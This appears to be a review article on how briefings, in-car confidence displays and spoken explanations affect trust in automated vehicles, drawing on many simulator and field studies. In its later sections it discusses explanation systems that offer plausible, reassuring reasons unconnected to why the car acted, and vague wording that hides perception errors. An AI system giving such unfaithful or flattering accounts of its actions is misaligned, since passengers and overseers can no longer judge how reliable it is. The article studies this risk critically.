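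Thirty people, almost all of them students, each completed 16 short trips in a simulator. The system's information and advice were right 100% of the time for one group, 75% for another and 50% for the third. A message before each trip described this reliability either positively or negatively. At a foggy junction, the system reported whether it had detected an obstacle and recommended braking or driving on. The participant then had about seven seconds to decide.

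People trusted the more reliable systems more, but were also less aware of the situation when using them. In their summary, Li and colleagues report these effects and others from the type of error, but none from the wording. This suggests that wording mattered less than performance, at least in this experiment. Each participant saw both wordings several times and may have realised that they meant the same thing. A buyer who reads only one of them in an advertisement cannot compare the two.

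### Do first explanations last?

This evidence could mean that the first explanation sets lasting expectations, or that experience soon overrides it. *Trust in automated vehicles* gives some support to the second reading, since it reviews the research and concludes that experience plays a vital role in calibration. It also argues that distance travelled is not a sufficient measure of experience.

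The Japanese results seem to favour experience, but they are a weak test of the two readings. All three briefings were true, and nothing in the drive contradicted them. Even people given the minimal briefing had been told to take over when an alert sounded, which is what they had to do. A first explanation may matter because it determines what surprises people, but this experiment contained no event that would surprise one group and not another.

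Beggiato and Krems did include such events, and their results partly support both readings. Experience corrected drivers' beliefs about the system. But drivers who had read the idealised description kept losing trust over six weeks, even as their beliefs became more accurate. The description they had read at the start still affected how they judged the problems they encountered.

One reading may therefore apply to drivers' beliefs about the car and the other to their trust in it. Drivers can correct a wrong belief about what the car does when they see it behave differently. Their trust also depends on whether the car behaves as described, so an honest description can protect trust from failures that are part of the system's normal behaviour. This explanation fits both experiments, but it rests heavily on three groups of 17 people using adaptive cruise control.

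This is also a problem for carmakers and regulators who want explanations to improve calibration, because a warning that keeps trust high after a failure is useful only if the car deserves that trust. In the Warwick experiment, people who were given a clear account of a very poor car trusted it nearly as much as others trusted a good one. They crashed less, which is a benefit if the explanation caused it, but their trust ratings would have been a bad guide to which car to ride in.

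Neither reading is very encouraging for rare limits, because drivers tend to forget a warning before they need it. A fair test would be to brief one group about a rare limit, leave another uninformed, and have both use the system for months before encountering the limit in a simulator. If the two groups reacted alike, the briefing's effect would have worn off.

None of these experiments explained two modes and then measured trust in each. Forster and colleagues came closest, but they reported results on understanding and operation, not trust. Their study doesn't show whether drivers who understand both modes better after reading the manual also trust each one the right amount.

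## Does showing the car's mode and confidence during the drive help?

A driver may have forgotten the manual's warning about fog by the time the fog arrives. A display could show that warning only while there is fog.

A display can show which mode is on, how close the car is to that mode's limits, and how confident the system is, meaning its estimate of the chance that it has interpreted the road correctly. These can change independently. If a car using BMW's Personal Pilot in a traffic jam speeds up from 30 to 57 km/h, the mode stays the same, but the margin below its 60 km/h limit shrinks from 30 to 3 km/h. A driver who can see the margin shrink can finish an email before the takeover request comes. If heavy rain starts, the speed margin doesn't change, but the system's confidence may fall. Designers hope that showing this information will improve resolution, so that trust falls and recovers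 along with the car's ability.

*Detection of new in-path targets by drivers* compares three displays for a stop-and-go cruise control. All three help drivers keep track of the mode, but only the one drawn like a radar screen also helps them keep track of where other vehicles are.

### Showing the limits of cruise control

Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visibile*, tested a display for a system that stays 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead and can use only about a third of the car's braking power. A yellow shape on a small screen combined three quantities:

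- Time headway is the distance to the car ahead divided by the driver's own speed. As it shrinks, the shape moves down the screen.
- Time to collision is the same distance divided by the closing speed. As it shrinks, the shape grows taller.
- Closing speed is the driver's own speed minus that of the car ahead. As it rises, the shape grows wider.

Suppose a driver is following at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a gap of 37.5 metres, and the car ahead suddenly slows to 15 m/s. The headway is still 37.5 / 25 = 1.5 seconds, so a display of headway alone would look normal. But the closing speed has jumped from 0 to 10 m/s, and the time to collision is 37.5 / 10 = 3.75 seconds. The shape becomes a tall, wide triangle. Dashed lines on the screen mark the limit of the cruise control's braking force, and if the triangle crosses them, the driver has to brake.

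Twenty-four people drove in a simulator, half of them with the display, and all could switch the cruise control on and off. In heavy traffic, the car ahead repeatedly braked harder than the cruise control could. Drivers with the display braked sooner and more often, and had no collisions, while the others had five.

The collision count is weaker evidence than the braking times. If each collision were equally likely in either group, all five would fall in the same group one time in 16. The evidence is weaker still if one driver had several of the collisions.

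The display didn't discourage drivers from using the cruise control when it was working. Both groups used it for about two-thirds of the time between failures. The groups differed in when they stepped in, which is a good sign for calibrated reliance, although Seppelt and Lee did not measure trust.

In rain, the display made no significant difference to how drivers handled failures. The display's shape faded from yellow to grey as the rain grew heavier, and froze whenever the radar lost the car ahead. Drivers mostly switched the cruise control off in the rain, so they met few failures. Seppelt and Lee also suspect that the fading made the freezing, which was the more useful cue, harder to see.

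This experiment compared the display with no display, so it couldn't show whether a simple warning would have worked as well. Seppelt and Lee (2019) compared continuous information with warnings alone in *Keeping the driver in the loop*, a simulator study with 48 drivers. Drivers with continuous information relied on the cruise control more appropriately, stepped in ahead of failures more often and understood the system better than those who only got warnings. In a second experiment, a display that combined pictures and sound did better than either alone.

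Seppelt (2009), in *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback*, predicted that such information would give people a more accurate mental model and better-calibrated trust. The later results support the prediction about mental models more directly than the one about trust.

### Less trust and faster takeovers

A continuous display can also lower trust, which is not necessarily a failure. In a 2013 experiment, Helldin and colleagues used seven bars in the instrument cluster to show the system's uncertainty. *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) reports that, compared with a control group, drivers who saw the bars spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things, but took over faster when they had to. They also trusted the system less, according to *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection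 and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025).

An invented example shows how people who trusted the car less could also look away from the road more. A Level 3 car drives for an hour, and six of the 60 minutes are difficult. A driver without a display watches the road half the time, at random, so on average she watches three of the difficult minutes. With an accurate display, she watches all six difficult minutes and a third of the other 54, or 24 minutes in total. She now looks away for 36 minutes instead of 30, but never during a difficult one. Her trust rating may still be lower, because the display repeatedly shows her that the car has limits.

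Helldin's drivers may have done something like this, or the bars may have made them more wary throughout. Either way, a researcher who measured only trust would have rejected the display, even though drivers who saw it took over faster.

The example supports such displays only at Level 3, because a Level 2 driver could take a reassuring display as permission to pick up a phone.

### A worried face and a racing heart

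Other displays have affected trust differently. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed drivers a simple drawing of an uncertain face when the situation was unclear. Kunze and colleagues report that this gave drivers more time before a potential collision, and Jansen and colleagues report that it improved trust and situational awareness.

The form of the display may explain why trust rose with the face and fell with the bars. A face that appears only in unclear situations lets drivers assume that all is well the rest of the time, whereas bars constantly remind them that the car may be unsure. Another possible reason, suggested by Jansen and colleagues, is that bars don't show what is causing the uncertainty. The experiments also differed in other ways, so neither explanation is certain.

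Kunze and colleagues put 34 participants in a simulated Level 3 car on a British motorway while fog reduced visibility from about a kilometre to 90 metres. For one group, an animated heart in the instrument cluster beat faster as the fog thickened, from 50 to 140 beats per minute, and the screen flashed red at each increase. The other group had no heart display. Both groups worked on a visual search task on a tablet. At the end, in thick fog, the car issued a takeover request because of a stopped vehicle ahead.

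Participants rated their trust as a percentage during the drive. Trust fell as the fog thickened among drivers who had the heartbeat, but stayed about the same among those who didn't, even though they could see the fog. Drivers without the heartbeat may not have realised that fog affects a car's sensors as well as human eyes.

The group with the display also looked at the road more in thick fog and spent less time on the tablet, while the other group's attention hardly changed. Their takeovers were safer, though not significantly faster:

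| | Without heartbeat | With heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 1.6 s | 2.8 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.5 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| Time until the driver first steered, braked or accelerated | 2.4 s | 2.1 s (not significant) |

This is some of the clearest evidence that a display can improve resolution. The trust ratings alone are less convincing, because someone who has just seen a heart racing at 140 beats per minute can easily guess what answer the researchers expect. The gaze and takeover results are harder to explain this way. But the experiment didn't set a failure rate for each level of fog, so it can't show whether a given percentage of trust was right.

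It also leaves open how much the heartbeat mattered. A driver who had just been told that fog weakens the sensors might have reacted the same way to the fog alone. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a group that is told about fog but has no display.

### Three days of commuting

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so people may have been reacting to something new. Jansen and colleagues, at Ulm University, followed 50 people in the US for three days. Each morning and evening, participants watched an eight-minute video of a commute through Ulm, filmed from the passenger seat. The researchers told them they were riding in an automated car that needed no human driver.

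Coloured overlays marked what the software had detected, with vehicles in blue, pedestrians and cyclists in red, and traffic signs in yellow. Icons above pedestrians' heads showed whether the software predicted they would cross. The overlays contained no percentage or warning level, but viewers could see the software's uncertainty when it missed someone, coloured the wrong object or kept changing its prediction.

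| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1–5) | 3.43 | 3.78 | 3.92 |

Ratings of safety and predictability were also higher on the third day than on the first. Mental workload and awareness of the situation did not change significantly. The increase in trust lasted for the three days, but the study can't show that the overlays caused it, because every participant saw them. Six uneventful rides might have raised trust anyway, just as drivers came to trust adaptive cruise control more as they got used to it. Jansen and colleagues cite a simulator study by Large and colleagues in which trust stayed stable over five days, but its set-up was too different for it to serve as a control group.

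It is also unclear whether the rise in trust was justified. The software that drew the overlays had no part in driving the car, so its mistakes never affected the driving. A viewer could watch it miss a cyclist and then see the car drive past safely. After six rides, that viewer might reasonably conclude that detection errors don't matter much, which would be a dangerous belief in a car that relied on the same software.

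The evening ratings also show no sign that trust fell when the software did worse. Some participants complained that detection was worse in the dark, with street lights labelled as signs. Yet average trust was slightly higher in the evening (3.73) than in the morning (3.69), though the evening ride always came second.

The comments were more critical than the ratings. Of the 25 people who commented, ten described incorrect overlays, such as a statue marked as a person, nine complained about clutter or flicker, and one reported headaches. Participants liked the blue vehicle overlay best, and several wanted the display to also show where the car was about to go.

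### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157, adopted in June 2020 and in force since January 2021, sets the minimum information that Level 3 lane-keeping systems, such as the Personal Pilot, must give the driver. A dedicated visual signal must show that the system is active and must change when the car issues a takeover request. At that point, the car must also shut off whatever the driver is watching on its built-in screens.

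*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the rules for assistance systems that need supervision. The driver remains responsible and must monitor the road at all times. The car must show the driver the system's status and detect when the driver has disengaged. The details are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a proposal for a May 2026 meeting that would require manufacturers to describe what the car does if the driver disengages during a manoeuvre.

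Both regulations are mainly about the mode and the driver's duty. Neither requires a graded display of confidence like the bars or the heartbeat, so experiments on those displays provide little evidence about whether the legal minimum works.

A status light can also confuse people even when it meets the rules. Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation*. They showed 80 people videos filmed from the driver's viewpoint, in which the instrument cluster of a 2017 Mercedes displayed what the Level 2 system was doing. This kind of test can show whether people understand a display when asked to look at it, but not whether they would notice it change while writing an email.

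### Overload

Drivers already have a lot to look at, and a confidence display adds to it. In the heartbeat experiment, drivers spent about 12% of the time before the takeover looking at the display. They reported more effort and got less done on the tablet than the other group, even in clear weather. Sound can overload people too. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) cites a study of a collision avoidance system in which extra spoken information cancelled out the benefit of high reliability.

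Seppelt and Lee found the opposite in their first experiment, where drivers also had to answer spoken questions about restaurants. In the rain drives, those with the display answered in 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds without it, and were no less accurate. The results probably differ because listening to questions left their eyes free, whereas in the other case drivers had to look at both the tablet and the heartbeat.

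If so, designers can reduce the load by not relying on a small screen that drivers must constantly check. *Continuous auditory feedback on the status of adaptive cruise control* proposes giving truck drivers a sound that blends with engine and wind noise, since frequent warning beeps may annoy them. In Kunze's doctoral thesis, people consistently ranked changes in colour and animation from low to high uncertainty, which suggests that drivers might read them at a glance.

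The display could also show less when there is little to report. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, recommend keeping information always present in complex, uncertain situations and using simple icons or pop-ups in predictable ones. A car might therefore show a single icon on a clear motorway and more detail as it approaches roadworks.

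### Habituation

People tend to stop noticing a signal that is always there and rarely matters. Kunze and colleagues cite research in which people who monitored a visual uncertainty display for a long time began to miss changes in it. They doubt that drivers would keep up the effort of monitoring one in a car that performs safely.

The cruise control experiments hardly test whether the display helps when failures are rare, because each 20-minute drive included up to 44 failures. Seppelt and Lee argue that their results may underestimate the display's benefit, since drivers neglect automation more when it seldom fails. But drivers who seldom see a failure also have less reason to look at the display. It is unclear which effect is larger.

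A signal that draws attention only when something changes should suffer less from this, and the red flash in the heartbeat display was meant to be such a signal. It worked over 20 minutes, but that doesn't show it would still work after a year of commuting. The three days of videos don't show whether people keep paying attention either, because participants rated their trust and workload but nobody tracked whether they were still looking at the overlays.

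### Confidence that is itself wrong

A display calibrates trust only if it is accurate. If a car shows 95% confidence on stretches of road that it handles correctly 80% of the time, a driver who believes the display will overtrust the car by 15 percentage points. Both the heartbeat and the triangle were accurate because the researchers controlled the fog and the braking. A real system may fail in ways it can't detect. If its sensors miss a stopped lorry, the display may show no drop in confidence.

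This could leave a driver worse off than having no display. In the invented hour of driving, suppose the display flags only one of the six difficult minutes. The driver watches that minute and a third of the other five, or about 2.7 minutes, compared with the three she would have watched without the display.

Some evidence suggests that inaccurate information slows takeovers. Taylor and colleagues gave 30 drivers in a simulator spoken information about upcoming events. The information was always right for one group and right 67% of the time for the other. The group with accurate information took over faster. The other group may have hesitated because they were checking the road for themselves, which is sensible when the source is unreliable.

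One remedy is for engineers to check the displayed confidence against recorded drives, as one would check weather forecasts against the actual weather. The car should correctly handle about 90% of the stretches on which it shows 90% confidence, and engineers can test this separately for rain, darkness and roadworks. Serious failures are rare, so the test needs a lot of driving, and it will miss conditions that the recordings don't contain.

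Another option is to show things that people can verify by looking out of the window. Jansen and colleagues cite work by Woide and colleagues, who found that information about detected vehicles builds trust only when users can check it, and that showing vehicles that aren't there undermines trust. Drivers can check the triangle in traffic because they can see the car ahead getting closer. People can check overlays too, because they can see when a pedestrian has no red outline. A single confidence figure would hide that error. One participant in the three-day study noticed that the software had missed several people at a bus stop. A supervising driver who notices this can brake, but a robotaxi passenger can do little with the information.

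## Do explanations of unexpected manoeuvres help?

A robotaxi is driving down a city street at 50 km/h when it brakes hard and stops. The passenger looks up from her phone and sees an empty road. Sensors on the roof have picked up a cyclist who is about to ride out from behind a parked van, but she can't see him from her seat. A confidence display might show her that the software is sure of something, but not what it is sure of. A spoken explanation could tell her more:

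| Message | Example | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| What | "Stopping." | The car meant to stop |
| Why | "Cyclist behind the van." | There is a hazard she can't see, and the car has found it |
| What next | "Moving off once he has passed." | The wait will be short, and she doesn't need to do anything |

The "what" message adds the least, because she has already felt the car stop, though it does suggest that the car hasn't broken down.

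Suppose a self-driving car brakes unexpectedly twice, once for a cyclist and once for a plastic bag. To a passenger in the back seat, the two stops feel the same. Braking for the cyclist should raise her trust a little and braking for the bag should lower it a little, so an explanation calibrates her trust only if it helps her tell the stops apart. If the car announced a cyclist both times, her trust would probably rise both times.

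### What drivers preferred and how they drove

In one of the best-known experiments on wording, drivers liked one message best but drove most safely with another. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, had 64 students drive a simulated 12 km route. The car braked by itself when debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared, and the driver did everything else. About a second before the car braked, one group heard "Car is braking" (what), another heard "Obstacle ahead" (why), a third heard both in one sentence, and a fourth heard nothing.

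Drivers who heard a reason, whether or not the car also described its action, rated the car more favourably, averaging 24.3 on an index of four adjectives compared with 21.4 among drivers who heard no reason. Koo and colleagues treat this index as a measure of trust, but one of the adjectives is "dominant", and a driver can find a car dominant without trusting it.

They also report that drivers felt best with the reason alone and worst with the combined message, which made them anxious. This result is less certain because, under the scoring method described, the averages printed for drivers' feelings would mean the opposite.

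The researchers recorded six aspects of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs. The groups differed only in how often drivers strayed over the edge of the road. Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" did this 2.8 times on average, while those who heard the combined message did it 1.1 times. Among drivers who did not hear the "what" message, hearing a reason made no difference.

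Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" led drivers to feel that the car was in charge, and so to pay less attention even to the steering, which was still their job. That is plausible, but they did not measure how responsible drivers felt. The result could also be due to chance. It was significant at the 1% level, but with six independent measures there is about a 6% chance that at least one would reach that level by luck.

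The obstacles in this experiment were also visible. A driver who hears "Obstacle ahead" can look up and see a jaywalker, whereas the passenger behind the parked van must rely on the message alone. A reason may therefore be more useful to her than it was to these students. The steering result doesn't apply to her because she can't steer the car.

### Seven seconds before, or one second after

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, tested when a self-driving car should explain an unexpected manoeuvre. Their 32 participants rode in a simulated Level 4 car and never had to take over. Each took four drives of six to eight minutes, and on each drive the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as changing lanes or choosing a new route.

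- **No explanation.** The car acted without comment.
- **Before.** Seven seconds ahead, the passenger heard, for example, "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."
- **After.** Within a second of the manoeuvre, the passenger heard, for example, "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes."
- **Permission.** The car explained what it wanted to do and asked the passenger to approve or refuse.

Participants rated their trust higher with explanations beforehand than in any of the other three conditions. When Du and colleagues averaged the "before" and "after" drives, trust was not significantly higher than with no explanation. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

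The drive in which the car asked permission received lower trust ratings than the one in which it gave explanations beforehand, but participants ranked the two about equally when they ordered all four drives by trust. They also rated the car that asked permission as less intelligent. The trust ratings and the ranking may differ because the questionnaire was mostly about the car's competence, while the ranking let participants give weight to being in control.

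The advantage of early explanations may be partly due to the events, because each condition used different ones. On the "before" drive the car slowed for an oversized vehicle, while on the "after" drive it changed lanes to avoid a truck that had stopped abruptly. Passengers may trust a car less after a sudden lane change, regardless of when the explanation comes.

Early explanations are also impossible when passengers most need them. At 50 km/h, a car travels 97 metres in seven seconds, but it can brake hard, at 8 m/s², and stop in under two seconds and about 12 metres. If the robotaxi had detected the cyclist seven seconds earlier, it could have slowed gently, and there would have been no sudden stop to explain. In a real emergency, the explanation will come during or after the braking, and Du and colleagues did not find that late explanations raised trust.

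Late explanations can still help people understand what happened. Du and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Körber and colleagues, in which drivers heard the reason for a takeover request afterwards. The drivers felt that they understood the system and the takeovers better. Their trust did not rise significantly, which isn't a failure if it was already about right.

### When should the car speak?

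A car that explained every manoeuvre would soon become tiresome. In *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020), participants watched 38 short driving clips, imagined themselves as passengers and ranked different wordings, such as stating only the car's action or also giving the reason. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) reports that these participants wanted explanations mainly in emergencies and near-crashes, which would include the sudden stop.

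Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, tested explanations with passengers in vehicles on real roads. The passengers saw mixed-reality graphics of what the car perceived, what it was attending to, or both, either constantly or only in risky situations. Showing what the car perceived improved trust, perceived safety and awareness of the situation without adding mental effort, even though it gave no reasons. For the passenger behind the van, an outline of the hidden cyclist might therefore work as well as a sentence about him.

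*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* summarises this study as showing that passengers prefer explanations in risky situations to constant explanations. Kim and colleagues conclude more cautiously that designers could use the car's estimate of traffic risk to time explanations, particularly when passengers feel overwhelmed. That estimate depends on the car's perception, so if the software mistakes a plastic bag for a child, it will calculate a high risk and give an urgent explanation for the stop.

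Timing is a more pressing problem with voice assistants in cars, because they can start a conversation at any moment. Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When 2Talk*, compared two ways of deciding when an assistant should talk. Their 41 participants sat in the front passenger seat of a fully automated car in virtual reality. One assistant spoke as soon as anything happened, while the other spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on the event and what the passenger was doing.

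The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7, first for the agent that always spoke and then for the selective one.

| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective agent | Interruption | Usefulness | Trust in the decision to speak or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.7 → 1.5 | 4.7 → 2.4 | 5.3 → 4.6 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Silent | 3.9 → 1.6 | 3.9 → 2.5 | 5.0 → 4.7 |
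| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with pauses | Spoke at once | 1.9 → 2.5 | 5.9 → 5.9 | 5.9 → 5.6 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with pauses | Waited | 4.0 → 2.6 | 4.0 → 4.2 | 4.4 → 4.9 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Waited | 4.3 → 2.5 | 5.1 → 4.8 | 4.7 → 5.0 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 4.4 → 2.2 | 3.6 → 2.4 | 4.3 → 5.0 |

The selective agent interrupted people much less, and overall they found its timing more appropriate. Waiting did little harm, because the news was still useful 20 seconds later. Silence made the agent less useful, even when passengers could see the pedestrian for themselves. Several wanted evidence that the car had detected the pedestrian too, and one commented that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". Passengers have even less evidence when they can't see the hazard themselves, such as a cyclist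 hidden behind a van.

Average trust was almost identical for the two agents (4.95 and 4.96), and none of the six differences in trust was statistically significant. But people who already trusted automated vehicles liked the selective agent better, and their earlier trust correlated at 0.79 with how much more appropriate they found it. An agent that adapted to each passenger's taste would therefore say least to the people who trust the car most, so any who overtrust it would get the least information that might correct them.

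These ratings also depend on context. In the emergency vehicle event, both agents gave the same recorded message at the same moment, but people found it slightly more disruptive when it came from the selective agent, perhaps because they had got used to the quiet. Hamid and colleagues chose every response in advance, and the messages were always correct. A real agent would have to identify the event and the passenger's activity itself, and would sometimes get them wrong.

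### A wrong reason for a good stop

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested the effect of wrong explanations when the car drives correctly. Their 232 participants watched simulated drives online, with a spoken and written explanation of each manoeuvre. Each participant saw nine scenes in three versions that differed only in the explanation.

| | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and wrong reason |
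|---|---|---|---|
| Example (the car brakes for a pedestrian) | "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." | "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road." | "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

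Getting only the reason wrong accounted for nearly two-thirds of the total drop in confidence. When an explanation also got the action wrong, confidence was even lower if the action described would have caused a crash.

However, participants' general trust in automated vehicles was about the same after the experiment as before it, although they felt they understood the vehicles' decisions less well. The experiment's design may also exaggerate the effect of wrong explanations, because anyone who has just watched the same scene with a correct explanation will notice a wrong one more easily than a passenger on a single ride would.

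Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people marked down driving that hadn't changed. But a wrong explanation can be evidence about the car. Suppose the robotaxi passenger thinks that one car in ten has poor perception, and that wrong reasons accompany 30% of stops in those cars and 2% in the others. She then hears one wrong reason. The probability that her car has poor perception rises from 10% to

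(0.1 × 0.30) / (0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.625,

or about 63%. She should be much less confident in the car, even though it stopped safely.

Now suppose that separate software writes the explanations and makes mistakes equally often in good cars and bad ones. The wrong reason then gives her no evidence about the driving, so the probability stays at 10%. Whether the participants were right to lose confidence depends on how closely the explanations were connected to the driving, which they could not know.

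Kaufman and colleagues suggest that designers could show separate indicators for the driving system and the explanation system, so that riders don't blame the driving for a bad explanation. They add that this could mislead riders if the two systems are connected.

### "Cyclist" or "road user"?

*A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether passengers feel safer when explanations are vague enough to hide the car's mistakes. The 39 participants took three rides of about four minutes in a virtual-reality Level 4 car.

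On one ride the explanations were vague. They described pedestrians as "road users", everything else that moved as a "vehicle", and a traffic light as a "traffic sign", without mentioning its colour. On the other two rides the explanations were specific and exposed the software's mistakes, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist or describing a green light as switched off. One of 22 explanations was wrong on one of these rides, and 12 of 24 on the other. None of the mistakes affected the driving.

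| Average per ride | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety (1–7) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Urge to take over (1–7) | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Button presses for feeling confused, anxious or unsafe | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

Vague explanations did not make people feel safer than specific ones that were nearly always right. The preprint *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) reported in its abstract that vague explanations led to lower feelings of safety, but the difference was only 0.04 points and the published version omits the claim. Specific explanations that were wrong half the time caused more anxiety than either of the other two kinds.

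These results could tempt a company whose perception software is poor to keep its explanations vague. Its passengers would probably be less anxious, but their trust would be no better calibrated. "Stopping for a road user" sounds the same whether the software correctly identifies 95% of the objects around it or only half, so passengers can't use it to tell good software from bad. One participant said of the vague ride that "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings". This participant credited the car with understanding because the explanations left out the details it might have got wrong.

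Vague explanations could still keep trust in the car closer to the level its driving justifies when a mistake has no effect on the driving, because hearing about such a mistake may lower trust for no good reason. But designers can't easily know in advance which mistakes are harmless. For example, pedestrians and cyclists move differently, so a car that confuses the two may misjudge where the person will be a second later.

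When the software can't tell whether a cyclist or a pedestrian is behind the van, the vague phrase "road user behind the van" is the most accurate explanation. If the car said "cyclist" when the software was certain and "road user" when it wasn't, passengers would get some idea of how well the car was identifying what was around it. Omeiza and colleagues didn't test this, because their vague ride used vague wording regardless of how certain the software was.

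### Was that really why the car stopped?

An explanation can be true and still not be the reason. Go back to the plastic bag, and suppose that the software mistook it for a child and braked. By coincidence, there really is a cyclist behind the van. Two messages are possible:

- **"Cyclist behind the van."** This is true, but it had nothing to do with the braking. When the cyclist rides out a moment later, the passenger is impressed.
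- **"Child in the road."** This is false, but it is what made the car brake. The passenger sees a plastic bag and trusts the car less.

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it gives the actual cause of the system's behaviour. Only the second message is faithful, and only that one would help her calibrate her trust better. But judging by the experiments on wrong explanations, passengers would rate it lower than the first, so a company that chose its explanations by passenger satisfaction would tend to favour the first.

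Whether an explanation helps depends largely on how it is produced. In *rationalisation*, separate software observes what the car does and suggests a sensible reason. Another approach ties the explanation to the calculations that control the car. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, a 2018 paper by Jinkyu Kim and colleagues, compared the two. Their driving model gave more weight to some regions of the camera image than to others when setting the car's speed and direction. The rationalising explainer selected regions to describe independently of the driving model, while the second explainer had to focus on the regions that model had used.

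The second explainer was less likely to mention something the driving model had ignored. But even when the model used the part of the image containing the van, it could have been reacting to the van, the cyclist or a shadow. People had also written the example explanations after watching videos of human drivers, so both explainers learned to give the reasons a person would give.

Language models have made rationalisation much easier. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) describes a simulated car that a passenger can ask to go fast, drive comfortably or stop. A neural network trained by trial and error controls the speed using eight numbers, including the distance to the car ahead, the state of the next traffic light and the distance to anyone on a pedestrian crossing. When the car goes against the passenger's request,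 a language model explains why.

Suppose the passenger has asked to go fast, and the car slows down with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. The language model can describe the situation and the action, but it doesn't have access to the network's calculations, so "Slowing for the pedestrian" is a reasonable guess that may be wrong. Braoui and colleagues say such a system should give a "clear and reassuring explanation", which is a different aim from explaining why the car actually slowed down.

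With only eight numbers, engineers could check the guess by changing one at a time and running the network again:

1. Remove the pedestrian and leave the light red. If the car no longer slows, the pedestrian was necessary for the slowing.
2. If it still slows, put the pedestrian back and turn the light green. If it slows again, either one was enough, and an explanation that mentions only the pedestrian is incomplete.
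3. Remove both. If the car still slows, something else is also enough to cause it, such as the speed limit or the car ahead.

The same test is much harder to run on a car that drives from camera images, because someone has to erase the cyclist from the video without leaving traces that affect the driving.

Some newer driving models write out their reasoning as well as planning a path. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, from 2025, writes a short account of what the car should do and why, then plans the car's movement. During training, a program translates the planned movement into simple actions, such as slowing or turning left, and rewards the model when these match the text. Another AI model grades the quality of the written reasoning.

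The developers of SimLingo, another 2025 model, tested the connection in the other direction, from words to driving. They gave the model the same scene with different written instructions and checked whether its planned path changed to match. Braoui and colleagues note that SimLingo has been validated only in simulation.

Checking that the car's words match its actions would catch "Merging right" when the car is braking, but not "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road" when the person is a pedestrian, because the car did brake. Grading the reasoning against the scene could catch that mistake, but it would still accept an explanation that cites the cyclist behind the van, who is really there but irrelevant. A model could also be rewarded for agreement by fitting its words to a path it would have chosen anyway. To find out whether the stated reason matters, engineers still have to change the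 scene and see whether the car behaves differently.

### What these studies measured

The experiments recorded a range of reactions, and only some of them concern trust:

| Study | Trust and feelings | Understanding | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | Opinion of the car, feelings while driving | Not measured | Driving errors |
| Du and colleagues | Trust, preference, anxiety | Not measured | Not measured |
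| Kim and colleagues | Trust, perceived safety | Awareness of the situation | Not reported in the summary |
| Hamid and colleagues | Trust in the agent's decision, preference | Not measured | Pupil size |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Comfort, confidence in the driving | Whether people felt they understood | Stated choice to rely on the car |
| Omeiza and colleagues | Perceived safety, anxiety | Not measured | Button presses, gaze |

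None of the experiments whose design is clear measured calibration, because none varied how well the car drove. Kaufman et al. and Omeiza et al. came closest, by varying how accurate the explanations were.

A direct test would put passengers in two cars, one that brakes only for real hazards and one that often brakes for plastic bags. In each car, some passengers would hear faithful explanations, some would hear plausible ones from a separate explainer, and some would hear none. If faithful explanations calibrate trust, the passengers who hear them should show the largest difference in trust between the two cars. Passengers who hear only plausible explanations might trust both cars about equally.

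## What happens to trust when the car fails?

The claim that failures break trust comes largely from research on decision aids. Dzindolet and colleagues' 2003 paper, *The role of trust in automation reliance*, describes three studies in which students used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of army terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students initially assumed the aid was trustworthy, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids.

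An explanation prevented this. Students who learned why the aid might go wrong trusted and relied on it more, even when their trust was unwarranted. The same happened with the weak car in the Warwick experiment.

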